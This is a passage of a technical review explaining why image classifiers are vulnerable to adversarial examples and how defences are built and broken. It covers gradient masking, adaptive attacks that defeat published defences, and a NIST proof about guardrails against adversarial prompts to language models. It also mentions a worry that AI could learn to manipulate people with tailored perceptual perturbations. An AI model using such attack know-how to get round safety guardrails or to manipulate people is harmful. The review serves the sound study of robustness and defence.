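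Linearity also leaves much unexplained, because a linear model need not be fragile. Suppose a linear model distinguishes an all-black image from an all-white one, and every weight is 0.01. The two images' scores differ by 30.72, so a shift of 0.96 doesn't change the classification. The same shift would change it for a typical image only if that image's score were close to the boundary between classes. A full explanation must therefore account for why training produces networks in which small, aligned changes affect the output more than everything a person can see in the image.

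### Non-robust features: patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to patterns in the data. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. An attacker can reverse one of these faint patterns with a similarly faint change to the input.

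In their framework, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. Take a task with two classes, and write the label $y$ as +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A useful but non-robust feature satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S} y f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0.$$

A feature can indicate the correct class on average but the wrong class after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. For example, a faint texture might have a value of 0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats. If an attacker can shift the value by 0.96, a dog's value can fall to −0.46, which indicates a cat. Ilyas contrasts such features with a floppy ear, which still indicates a dog after small changes to its pixels (*Malevolent Machine Learning*, Communications of the ACM).

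To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network on ordinary images. They then altered each training image slightly until the network assigned it to a different class, and changed the label to match. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "frog", although it still looks like a dog. They trained a new network only on these altered images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

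| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking because its labels follow a fixed rule. If every dog is relabelled "frog", a dog's visible shape predicts "frog" perfectly in the training data. A network that relied on shapes would then classify ordinary dogs as frogs and get almost everything wrong. The new network reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned the faint frog patterns that the attack added, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs of frogs.

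The same idea explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on the same data should pick up many of the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on altered images made with one network. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) used a network trained to resist attacks to build a new set of training images that kept only the features the network relied on. Standard training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. When the images were built with a standard network instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training method was the same in both cases, so robustness must depend partly on the training data.

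In one of several published replies, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations might include traces of visible features, such as a little of a frog's colour. With random labels, no other visible feature would reliably indicate a different class, so a classifier could learn from these traces. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the random-label data, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so leakage explains part of the random-label result. After training on the fixed-rule data, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so leakage does not explain the 43.7% accuracy obtained with that data.

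Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that other adversarial examples contain no useful features. His attack searched for changes that fooled one network but not ten similar ones. It succeeded on 98.6% of images, almost as often as a standard attack. However, only 0.8% of its examples fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, because it had learned to associate the visible shapes with the wrong labels.

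Even with the standard attack, the outcome depended on the settings. In Nakkiran's version, with the 8/255 budget, the new network gave 23.7% of ordinary photographs the correct label and 40.4% the label expected if it went by the visible shape. It had learned from the faint patterns but relied more on the shapes.

Nakkiran also built a task with no faint patterns to exploit. The images were almost entirely black (−1) or white (+1), with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A linear classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 then flipped its prediction for nearly every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data. Here the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels,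 which links adversarial examples to the overfitting discussed earlier.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can be bugs. They had claimed only that fixing every bug would not be enough, because a network could still rely on useful patterns that an attacker can reverse. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer and that a new network trained on them learned nothing useful, as their account of transfer predicts. The response defends the original claim well, but it means that non-robust features cannot be the whole explanation.

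How useful these features are also depends on how a network learns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images containing only non-robust features, using three methods that need no labels. One method hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in. They then measured how accurate a simple classifier was when it used what each network had learned, as a fraction of its accuracy when the network had learned from ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest fraction was 0.31 for non-robust features and 0.79 for robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. However, they had extracted the features from networks trained with labels, and networks trained by other methods may use faint patterns of their own. Li and colleagues also found that training on the supposedly robust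 images gave only limited robustness against a stronger set of attacks, which weakens the evidence that cleaning the data is enough to make a network robust.

### Superposition: features stored in overlapping directions

Another explanation concerns how networks store information. A layer with 500 neurons has 500 independent directions in which to represent things, but a network may need thousands of features. It can fit them in by giving them directions that partly overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly an image activates it, then reading out feature $j$ gives

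$$a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

When features overlap, activating one also slightly activates the others, which is called interference. An ordinary image activates few features, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.05 and the attacker raises each by 0.2, the total interference is 1, as if the cat feature itself were fully active.

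In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied adversarial examples in a toy model. Each input holds some evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must compress the evidence into fewer numbers than there are classes before giving its answer. The researchers can recalculate the correct answer after any change to the input, so they know when an attack has caused a wrong answer without changing the correct one.

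Suppose a network stores evidence for four classes in two numbers. It represents A as (1, 0), B as (0, 1), C as (−1, 0) and D as (0, −1), so evidence for C cancels evidence for A, and evidence for D cancels evidence for B. The network rarely makes mistakes if most of the evidence in a typical input is zero. The attacker starts with a less typical input and changes each piece of evidence by 0.06.

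| | A | B | C | D | Network's score for A | Network's score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After the attack | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The correct answer is still A, but the network now answers B. Half of the shift came from C and D, which are irrelevant to the choice between A and B. A network with four numbers could have stored each class separately and would have answered correctly.

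The most efficient attack from class $j$ to class $k$ changes the evidence for any class $i$ in proportion to $v_i^\top(w_k - w_j)$, where $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the directions in which the network reads out the two classes. Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with attacks found by projected gradient descent. The predicted and observed attack directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A close match is unsurprising in a linear network, since the attack follows the slopes that the formula describes. All 1,000 attempted attacks failed when the network had one dimension per class, which is a more informative result.

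The toy model also reproduces the transfer of attacks between networks. When the pieces of evidence were independent, networks trained from different starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 98% when the evidence was correlated in a way that forced every network into nearly the same arrangement.

For real photographs, the team trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the output. They used only the output weights to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, the predictions correlated at 0.89 with the actual effects when the layer had two dimensions, but at only 0.16 when it had ten. Restricting the layer to two dimensions also cut accuracy on unaltered images from 89% to 59%, so the strongest evidence comes from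 rather unnatural networks. Attacks still succeed when the layer is wide enough for all ten classes, but overlap among the output classes then explains little about them. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial examples. Their method covers only the final layer, and the unlabelled features in earlier layers may overlap more.

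Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied those earlier layers. In a toy model that packed 100 features into 20 dimensions, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and training the model against attacks reduced superposition. They then examined ImageNet networks with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates a layer's activity using a few features at a time. The approximation was better for more robust networks, which suggests that their features overlap less. In the last stage of a standard network, images altered by projected gradient descent activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for ordinary photographs.

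This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Images altered by the fast gradient sign method activated only 128 features in the same stage, although that attack also fools standard networks. A robust network might also be easier to rebuild because it represents less detail about each image. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness. If they are right that superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples, a network can't become more robust without representing fewer features, because overlap lets it represent so many.

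### Oversized perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues start from the set of images that a network accepts as a given class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for class $c$ as every possible image that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

A person would recognise almost none of the images in a standard network's manifold for "cat" as cats. Sampling from this manifold starts with random noise, which is changed step by step until the network's confidence in "cat" passes 90%. The resulting images usually still look like noise.

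They measure the size of this set mainly by its participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions the samples spread out in. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ are the variances of the samples along $D$ perpendicular directions, the ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

A hundred directions with equal variance give a ratio of 100. One direction with variance 10 and ten directions with variance 0.1 give a ratio of only 1.2, because nearly all the variance is in a single direction.

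| Images measured | Values per image | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Manifolds of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| Manifold of a standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Manifold of a standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

Another way of estimating dimension gives about 20 for the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the gap does not depend on the exact measure. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text, has manifolds of over 135,000 dimensions. They have just as many dimensions for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

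The proposed link to adversarial examples is that a set spreading out in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every image. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a toy manifold, a solid ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions placed at random in the space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid has the leading term

$$\frac{D-d}{6}.$$

The term is divided by 6 because the squared difference between two random brightness values averages 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in $D-d$ directions, so the difference in those directions is not reduced. For $d=20$, the term is $3{,}052/6 \approx 509$, which gives a distance of 22.6, almost the same as between two random images. For $d=3{,}060$, it is $12/6 = 2$, which gives a distance of 1.4. The standard CIFAR-10 budget allows changes with an L2 length of up to about 1.7, so an attacker could reach the 3,060-dimensional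 manifold but not the 20-dimensional one.

But the leading term exaggerates the effect, because the ellipsoid also has a limited size in the directions it covers. A second term in the formula accounts for this. In simulations with both effects, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50, which is still a distance of about 7, four times the longest permitted change. The toy model therefore supports the trend but does not show that attacks will succeed.

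Real networks follow the trend. Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds. The squared distance from random noise to the manifold was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter but showed the same pattern. In the most robust networks, some samples from the smallest manifolds looked like the right animal. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from manifolds of 80 to 140 dimensions.

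Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become robust without lower-dimensional manifolds. High dimension and vulnerability are correlated, but this does not establish that one causes the other, because training against attacks might reduce both separately. The sampling method also makes the two hard to tell apart. Random noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a network needs only a tiny change to classify noise as a cat, the samples remain almost pure noise, and their ratio stays near 3,072. A figure of 3,060 may therefore largely reflect the fact that small changes fool the network, which is what needs explaining.

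Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, so many of their correct answers fall below the 90% threshold. Their manifolds may be smaller partly because their confidence is lower overall. Lower confidence does not guarantee correct labels. The RBF network, for example, misclassified most altered digits with 1.2% confidence.

High dimension alone also doesn't make a classifier fragile. A classifier that separates black images from white ones by average brightness labels about half of all possible images as white, and that set extends in essentially every direction. Yet no small change can turn a black image into a white one, because the black and white images both lie far from the boundary. A direct test would be to train a network to have smaller manifolds, without showing it any attacks, and see whether its robust accuracy rises.

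### Which explanations can be true together?

These accounts overlap a good deal. An attack on a photograph of a dog can combine thousands of small effects that add up almost linearly, exploit faint patterns that predict "cat", and end inside an enormous cat manifold, the region of inputs the network classifies as "cat". Linearity explains how small changes to the input produce a large change in the output, while non-robust features and superposition are possible reasons why changes in particular directions are harmful. The manifold measurements describe the resulting region, and could be correct even if some other mechanism produces it.

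The two explanations that conflict most sharply are non-robust features and superposition. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a pattern's fragility to what it looks like in the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same pattern could be robust or fragile, depending on whether the network stores it in a direction that overlaps with others. The superposition account predicts that vulnerability would fall sharply if every feature had its own direction and the data stayed the same. The non-robust features account predicts little change, since the faint patterns would still help to predict the labels. The four-class toy model cannot settle this, because its inputs contain no faint patterns.

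Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can also explain the relabelling experiment, because an attack would activate a mixture of interfering features that are useful on ordinary images. But a new network could learn from this mixture only if it stored the features similarly. If this explanation is right, the experiment should fail when the two networks' features overlap differently, even if both networks rely on the same patterns in the data.

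Nakkiran's results on black and white images are hard to explain with either account. The task has no faint patterns to learn, and its two classes do not need to share a direction. Memorising wrong labels still made the network vulnerable to adversarial examples, so at least some of them need a separate explanation.

The manifold account makes the boldest prediction, that no photograph classifier can be highly robust while its manifolds fill most of image space. One of the 18 networks already fits this prediction poorly, with 43% robust accuracy and manifolds of roughly 1,400 to 3,000 dimensions. A network with manifolds this large and much higher robust accuracy would refute the prediction.

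## Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

A better method could remove adversarial examples if they come from how engineers train networks or how networks store features. Several theorems suggest that no method can, at least for some kinds of data. These theorems apply to photographs only if photographs satisfy their assumptions.

### Rare errors that are close to everything

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The spheres were in 500-dimensional space and had radii of 1 and 1.3. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then attacked it by moving points along their own sphere, so the correct label never changed. They still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points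 on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 such random points were 1.25 apart.

The cause is concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. The squared coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1, so in $n$ dimensions a typical coordinate has a size of about $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, and the errors form a cap around the north pole. In three dimensions, the cap contains only points with a height above 0.98, far from the equator. In 500 dimensions hardly any points are that high, so the cap has to reach down to a height of about 0.10 to contain 1% of them. Most points have heights near zero, so they are about 0.1 from an error.

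Any other shape would be worse for the classifier. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how a region's shape affects what lies near it, implies that a cap has the greatest average distance from the other points on the sphere of any region its size. Gilmer and colleagues used it to prove that a classifier with accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere has an average distance to its nearest error of at most about

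$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has covered a share $p$ of cases. For 99% accuracy it is 2.33, which gives a distance of 0.10. For one error in a million it is 4.75, which gives 0.21. Making errors 10,000 times rarer therefore only doubles the distance. The three architectures they tested all came close to this limit.

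The bound applies only to classifiers that make some errors. A network that squares its inputs, which suits this task, learned to separate the spheres perfectly given unlimited data and then had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that should produce a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

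The bound also assumes that the data vary equally in every direction, whereas handwritten digits vary mostly along a few. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the images but was at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows a much more robust classifier with about the same error rate.

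*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the same reasoning to random noise added to an image, which has the required distribution by construction. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 photograph, made by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per colour value. The noise has a typical L2 length of 5.5, but at least half of all the noisy copies must lie within an L2 distance of 0.23 of an error. A network cannot be robust around these copies unless it makes fewer mistakes in noise. The result does not guarantee that the original photograph is also this close to an error.

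### From spheres to images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar theorem for images whose colour values lie between 0 and 1. It applies to any class that a classifier assigns to at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class either gets the wrong label or has an adversarial example within L2 distance $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at least

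$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

Here $U$ is the highest density of the class's images relative to an even spread over all possible images, so it measures how tightly packed the class is. If the images are spread evenly, $U = 1$, and 99.97% of them are within a distance of 1 of an error. For comparison, an all-black and an all-white CIFAR-10 image are 55 apart.

However, images from an evenly spread class would look like television static. Suppose a class used only half the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values. It would occupy $1/2^{3072}$ of the space, so $U$ would be at least $2^{3072}$. The formula would then guarantee nothing for distances below about 18, whereas the standard L-infinity budget allows changes with an L2 length of at most 1.7. Photographs are much more constrained than this, since the measurements in the previous section gave a CIFAR-10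 class only 10 to 20 dimensions. If photographs lie exactly on a surface with so few dimensions, $U$ is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding slight noise to every image so that the class has some volume, but its density would still be enormous.

The guarantee is also weakest for L-infinity budgets, the most widely used kind. With a budget of 8/255, the formula guarantees nothing even when $U = 1$. Shafahi and colleagues found sets of images that nearly match the formula, so a better proof could not improve it much.

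They also showed that having more pixels does not by itself make a problem harder. If every pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a two-by-two block of identical pixels, the image has four times as many values, but its L2 length and the L2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier both double. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool than classifiers of MNIST digits enlarged to almost the same number of values. They attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers $U$. They call the question of inevitability "ill-posed" because every problem has a limit on robustness that depends on the data and on what the attacker may do, and nobody knows the limit for real photographs.

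Theorists have since proved results in both directions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a theorem that adversarial examples are avoidable if each class is concentrated in a small enough region. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist in several kinds of image network with random weights. This result relies on an assumption about the network instead of the data, but training is supposed to make the weights far from random.

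### How much data does robustness require?

A robust classifier may exist but be hard to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, using two classes whose opposite patterns are hidden in Gaussian noise.

Suppose each example has 10,000 inputs. In one class, each input averages +1 or −1 according to a fixed pattern, and in the other class all the signs are reversed. The noise on each input has a standard deviation of 5. A learner with a single training example can multiply it by its label, +1 or −1, and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. On new examples, the score averages 10,000 in the correct direction with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right.

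An attacker who may change each input by 0.25 can shift the score by 0.25 times the total size of the weights. That comes to about 10,200, enough to cancel an average score. Most of the weights' size comes from noise in the single training example. This noise hardly affects ordinary predictions, but the attacker can exploit it. If the learner averages ten examples, much of the noise cancels. The attacker can then shift the score by only about 3,800, and the classifier withstands nearly every attack.

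Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, so that one example is always enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. They proved that the number $n$ needed for robustness satisfies

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d,$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants and $\varepsilon$ is the L-infinity budget, within a certain range. With 100 times as many inputs, a learner needs roughly ten times as many examples. The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm, but it assumes that the pattern is random and the learner knows nothing about it in advance. A method whose inductive bias suited the pattern could need less data.

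The type of data matters too. In a second model, every input value is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two undoes any small change, and one example is enough again. MNIST images are mostly pure black and white, which may be why robust training works so well on them. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network at the time classified 47% of attacked test images correctly, about 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images. More data might narrow this generalisation gap.

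### Accuracy against robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task where more data would not help. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. The first input equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ inputs is only weakly predictive of $y$, and is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

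With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak clue is almost useless. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who changes each input by 0.06 can move the mean to $-0.03y$, which makes that classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 is too small to reverse the sign of the first input, so a classifier that uses only that input is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

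No classifier can combine the advantages of both. To reach 99% accuracy, it has to be right in at least four-fifths of the 5% of cases where the first input is wrong, which requires relying on the weak clues. When an attacker reverses the weak clues of an ordinary example, the result looks just like an example from the other class whose first input is wrong. The classifier therefore gets at least four-fifths of the attacked ordinary examples wrong, and its robust accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, a classifier with ordinary accuracy $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$.

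Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) object in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes in this task overlap, so the same input can come from either one. They measured how far apart the classes are in real image collections. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in L-infinity distance, nearly seven times the standard budget of 0.031. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class is 0.220. Three other collections also had gaps more than twice the usual budget, after the researchers excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images.

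If such a gap separates all possible images of different classes, a perfect and fully robust classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class that contains the closest possible image. An attacked CIFAR-10 photograph would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other, so the attack could never change the answer. If the gap also exists for photographs outside the collection, the trade-off does not have to hold for image classification in general.

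But the rule requires every possible image of each class. A learner has only a sample, and the closest image in it may belong to the wrong class. With the nested spheres, a point on the outer sphere is usually closer to sample points on the inner sphere than to those on its own sphere. Yang and colleagues found that robust training methods did much better on training images than on test images, and that dropout narrowed the difference. Their results suggest that the main obstacle is generalisation, as Schmidt and colleagues had argued, rather than a conflict built into the images.

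### The NIST proof

In June 2026 NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system from every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, by NIST scientist Vassilev (2025), contains the proof. It covers all text that someone could send to a language model, rather than changes of limited size to an original input, so a plain request for bomb-making instructions counts as an adversarial prompt. The proof therefore does not directly address whether an image classifier can withstand small changes.

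The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses the statement "every program that outputs prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, but there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless text to one produces another. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Suppose a checker could verify a proof that some forbidden prompt can only be output by a program longer than a million bits. A program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt with a valid proof. This program might need 10,000 bits for its instructions and 20 more to store the number one million. A program of about 10,000 bits would then output a prompt that supposedly requires more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify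 any such proof, even though the statement is often true.

Vassilev proves, then, that no checker can determine how far every forbidden prompt can be compressed. He concludes that some forbidden prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow, because a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The theorem would apply even to a filter that rejected everything. Such a filter would be useless, but no prompt could evade it. Vassilev's second theorem, for systems that accept prompts of limited length, uses the same kind of statement and has the same gap.

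NIST recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and plan for quick recovery. The long record of successful attacks makes this good advice.

### Are people robust?

People are the usual evidence that robustness is possible, because they still see a panda in the altered photograph. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether attacks on networks affect people too. They altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, and gave some of the networks an extra layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. Each pixel could change by up to 32/255 of the brightness range, which is four times the CIFAR-10 standard and large enough to notice. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut short further processing.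 They then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

People made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on photographs to which the same perturbation had been added upside down. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. When a picture of an aeroplane was altered to look like a dog to the networks, for example, people chose "dog" over "cat" more often than chance.

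The altered photographs generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues give two possible reasons. The brain's feedback connections, which these networks lack, may make people more robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable as networks, but to different perturbations.

Veerabadran and colleagues, who include Elsayed and the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then removed the time limit and reduced the budget to between 2/255 and 16/255. In each of three online experiments, nearly 400 people compared two altered versions of the same picture. In one experiment, for example, they might see an omelette altered towards "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other, and have to say which looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. At 2/255, people chose the same version as the networks 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the effect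 grew with the budget. A network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations made the same choice as those networks 85.3% of the time.

Participants made few mistakes when asked to name what an altered picture showed, even at 16/255. The perturbations biased a forced choice between odd options by only two points, whereas they completely change a network's answer. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, still finds the result worrying because it suggests that AI could learn to manipulate people with material designed for their particular brains, but such a small bias is weak evidence for manipulation that strong.

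Other perturbations affect people much more. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small changes computed on ordinary networks had almost no effect on people's judgements, while those computed on adversarially trained networks greatly disrupted them. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks within the 8/255 budget that made people see a house as a road and a sea as a mountain.

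It is unclear whether people are making mistakes in such cases. If most observers see a mountain in the altered image, the correct label may have changed, and a network that labels it "mountain" is arguably right. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the judgement of people with unlimited time as correct, but by that standard those people can never be wrong. How robust people are therefore depends partly on how the correct label is defined.

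These experiments weaken the human comparison but do not refute it. The figures of 52% and 85.3% both come from attacks computed on other networks, so people are much more robust than networks to attacks of that kind. But standard tests of robust accuracy let the attacker compute gradients through the network being attacked. Nobody can do that with a brain, so nobody knows how well people would withstand an attacker with the same kind of access.

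## How much robustness have defences achieved on images?

Under the standard budget of 8/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of zero, while the best defended networks reach about 75%. Nearly all of that progress comes from adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks made against it as it learns.

### How adversarial training works

Mądry and colleagues train the network to minimise their worst-case loss instead of the ordinary average loss:

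$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most for each image, and the defender solves the outer problem by finding weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low despite these changes.

Each training step starts by making a small random change to every image in a batch. Ten steps of projected gradient descent then make the changes more damaging while the weights stay fixed. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), each of these ten steps moves every colour value by 2/255. Gradient descent then updates the weights once to lower the loss on the altered images under their original labels. The next batch needs new attacks because the network has changed.

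A common refinement, called TRADES, also trains on the unaltered images and penalises any difference between the network's predictions for an image and for its altered copy. Increasing the weight of this penalty generally lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. An attack step takes less computation than an ordinary training step because it calculates slopes for the pixels but not for the weights.

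A ten-step attack may not find the worst change to an image, so a network trained against it can resist that attack and still fail against a stronger one.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Researchers have proposed many defences that need less compute, but most failed when tested with proper attacks. The usual reason is gradient masking, in which the defence distorts the gradients that an attack follows without removing the adversarial examples.

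Suppose an engineer multiplies a network's ten output scores by 1,000 before converting them into probabilities. This doesn't change which score is largest, so the network labels every image, adversarial or not, as it did before. But a lead of one point becomes a lead of 1,000, and the probability left for the other labels is around $e^{-1000}$, which a computer rounds to zero. The loss on a correctly classified image is then zero, and so are all its slopes. Projected gradient descent has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust. An attacker can remove the multiplication, compute an adversarial image, and use it to fool the "defended" network as easily as before. Researchers call an attack designed for a particular defence an adaptive attack.

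In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, demonstrated an attack on a defence that had appeared at a leading computer security conference that year. The defended network classified 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. The attack supplied with the defence's code raised accuracy to 100% on the images he tested. An attack should lower accuracy, so this one was changing the images in the wrong direction. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

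The defence was probably Sabre, which the same conference accepted in 2024. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes how Carlini broke four versions of it. He corrected one line of the first version's evaluation code, and its robust accuracy fell to 0%. Sabre's developers added a new component, but changing one more line reduced accuracy below that of an undefended baseline. They revised the code again, and he reduced accuracy to 0% by disabling a single line. He broke the fourth version by adding a minus sign to one of the attack's settings.

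Carlini finds this record worrying because image classifiers ought to be easy to test. Gradient descent can find their weaknesses automatically, whereas people have to find bugs in conventional software one by one.

### A standard test and its limits

In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a test with no settings that a defence's designers could choose badly. Three of the attacks follow gradients in different ways. The fourth changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. It does not use gradients, so masking them does not stop it. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that when Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

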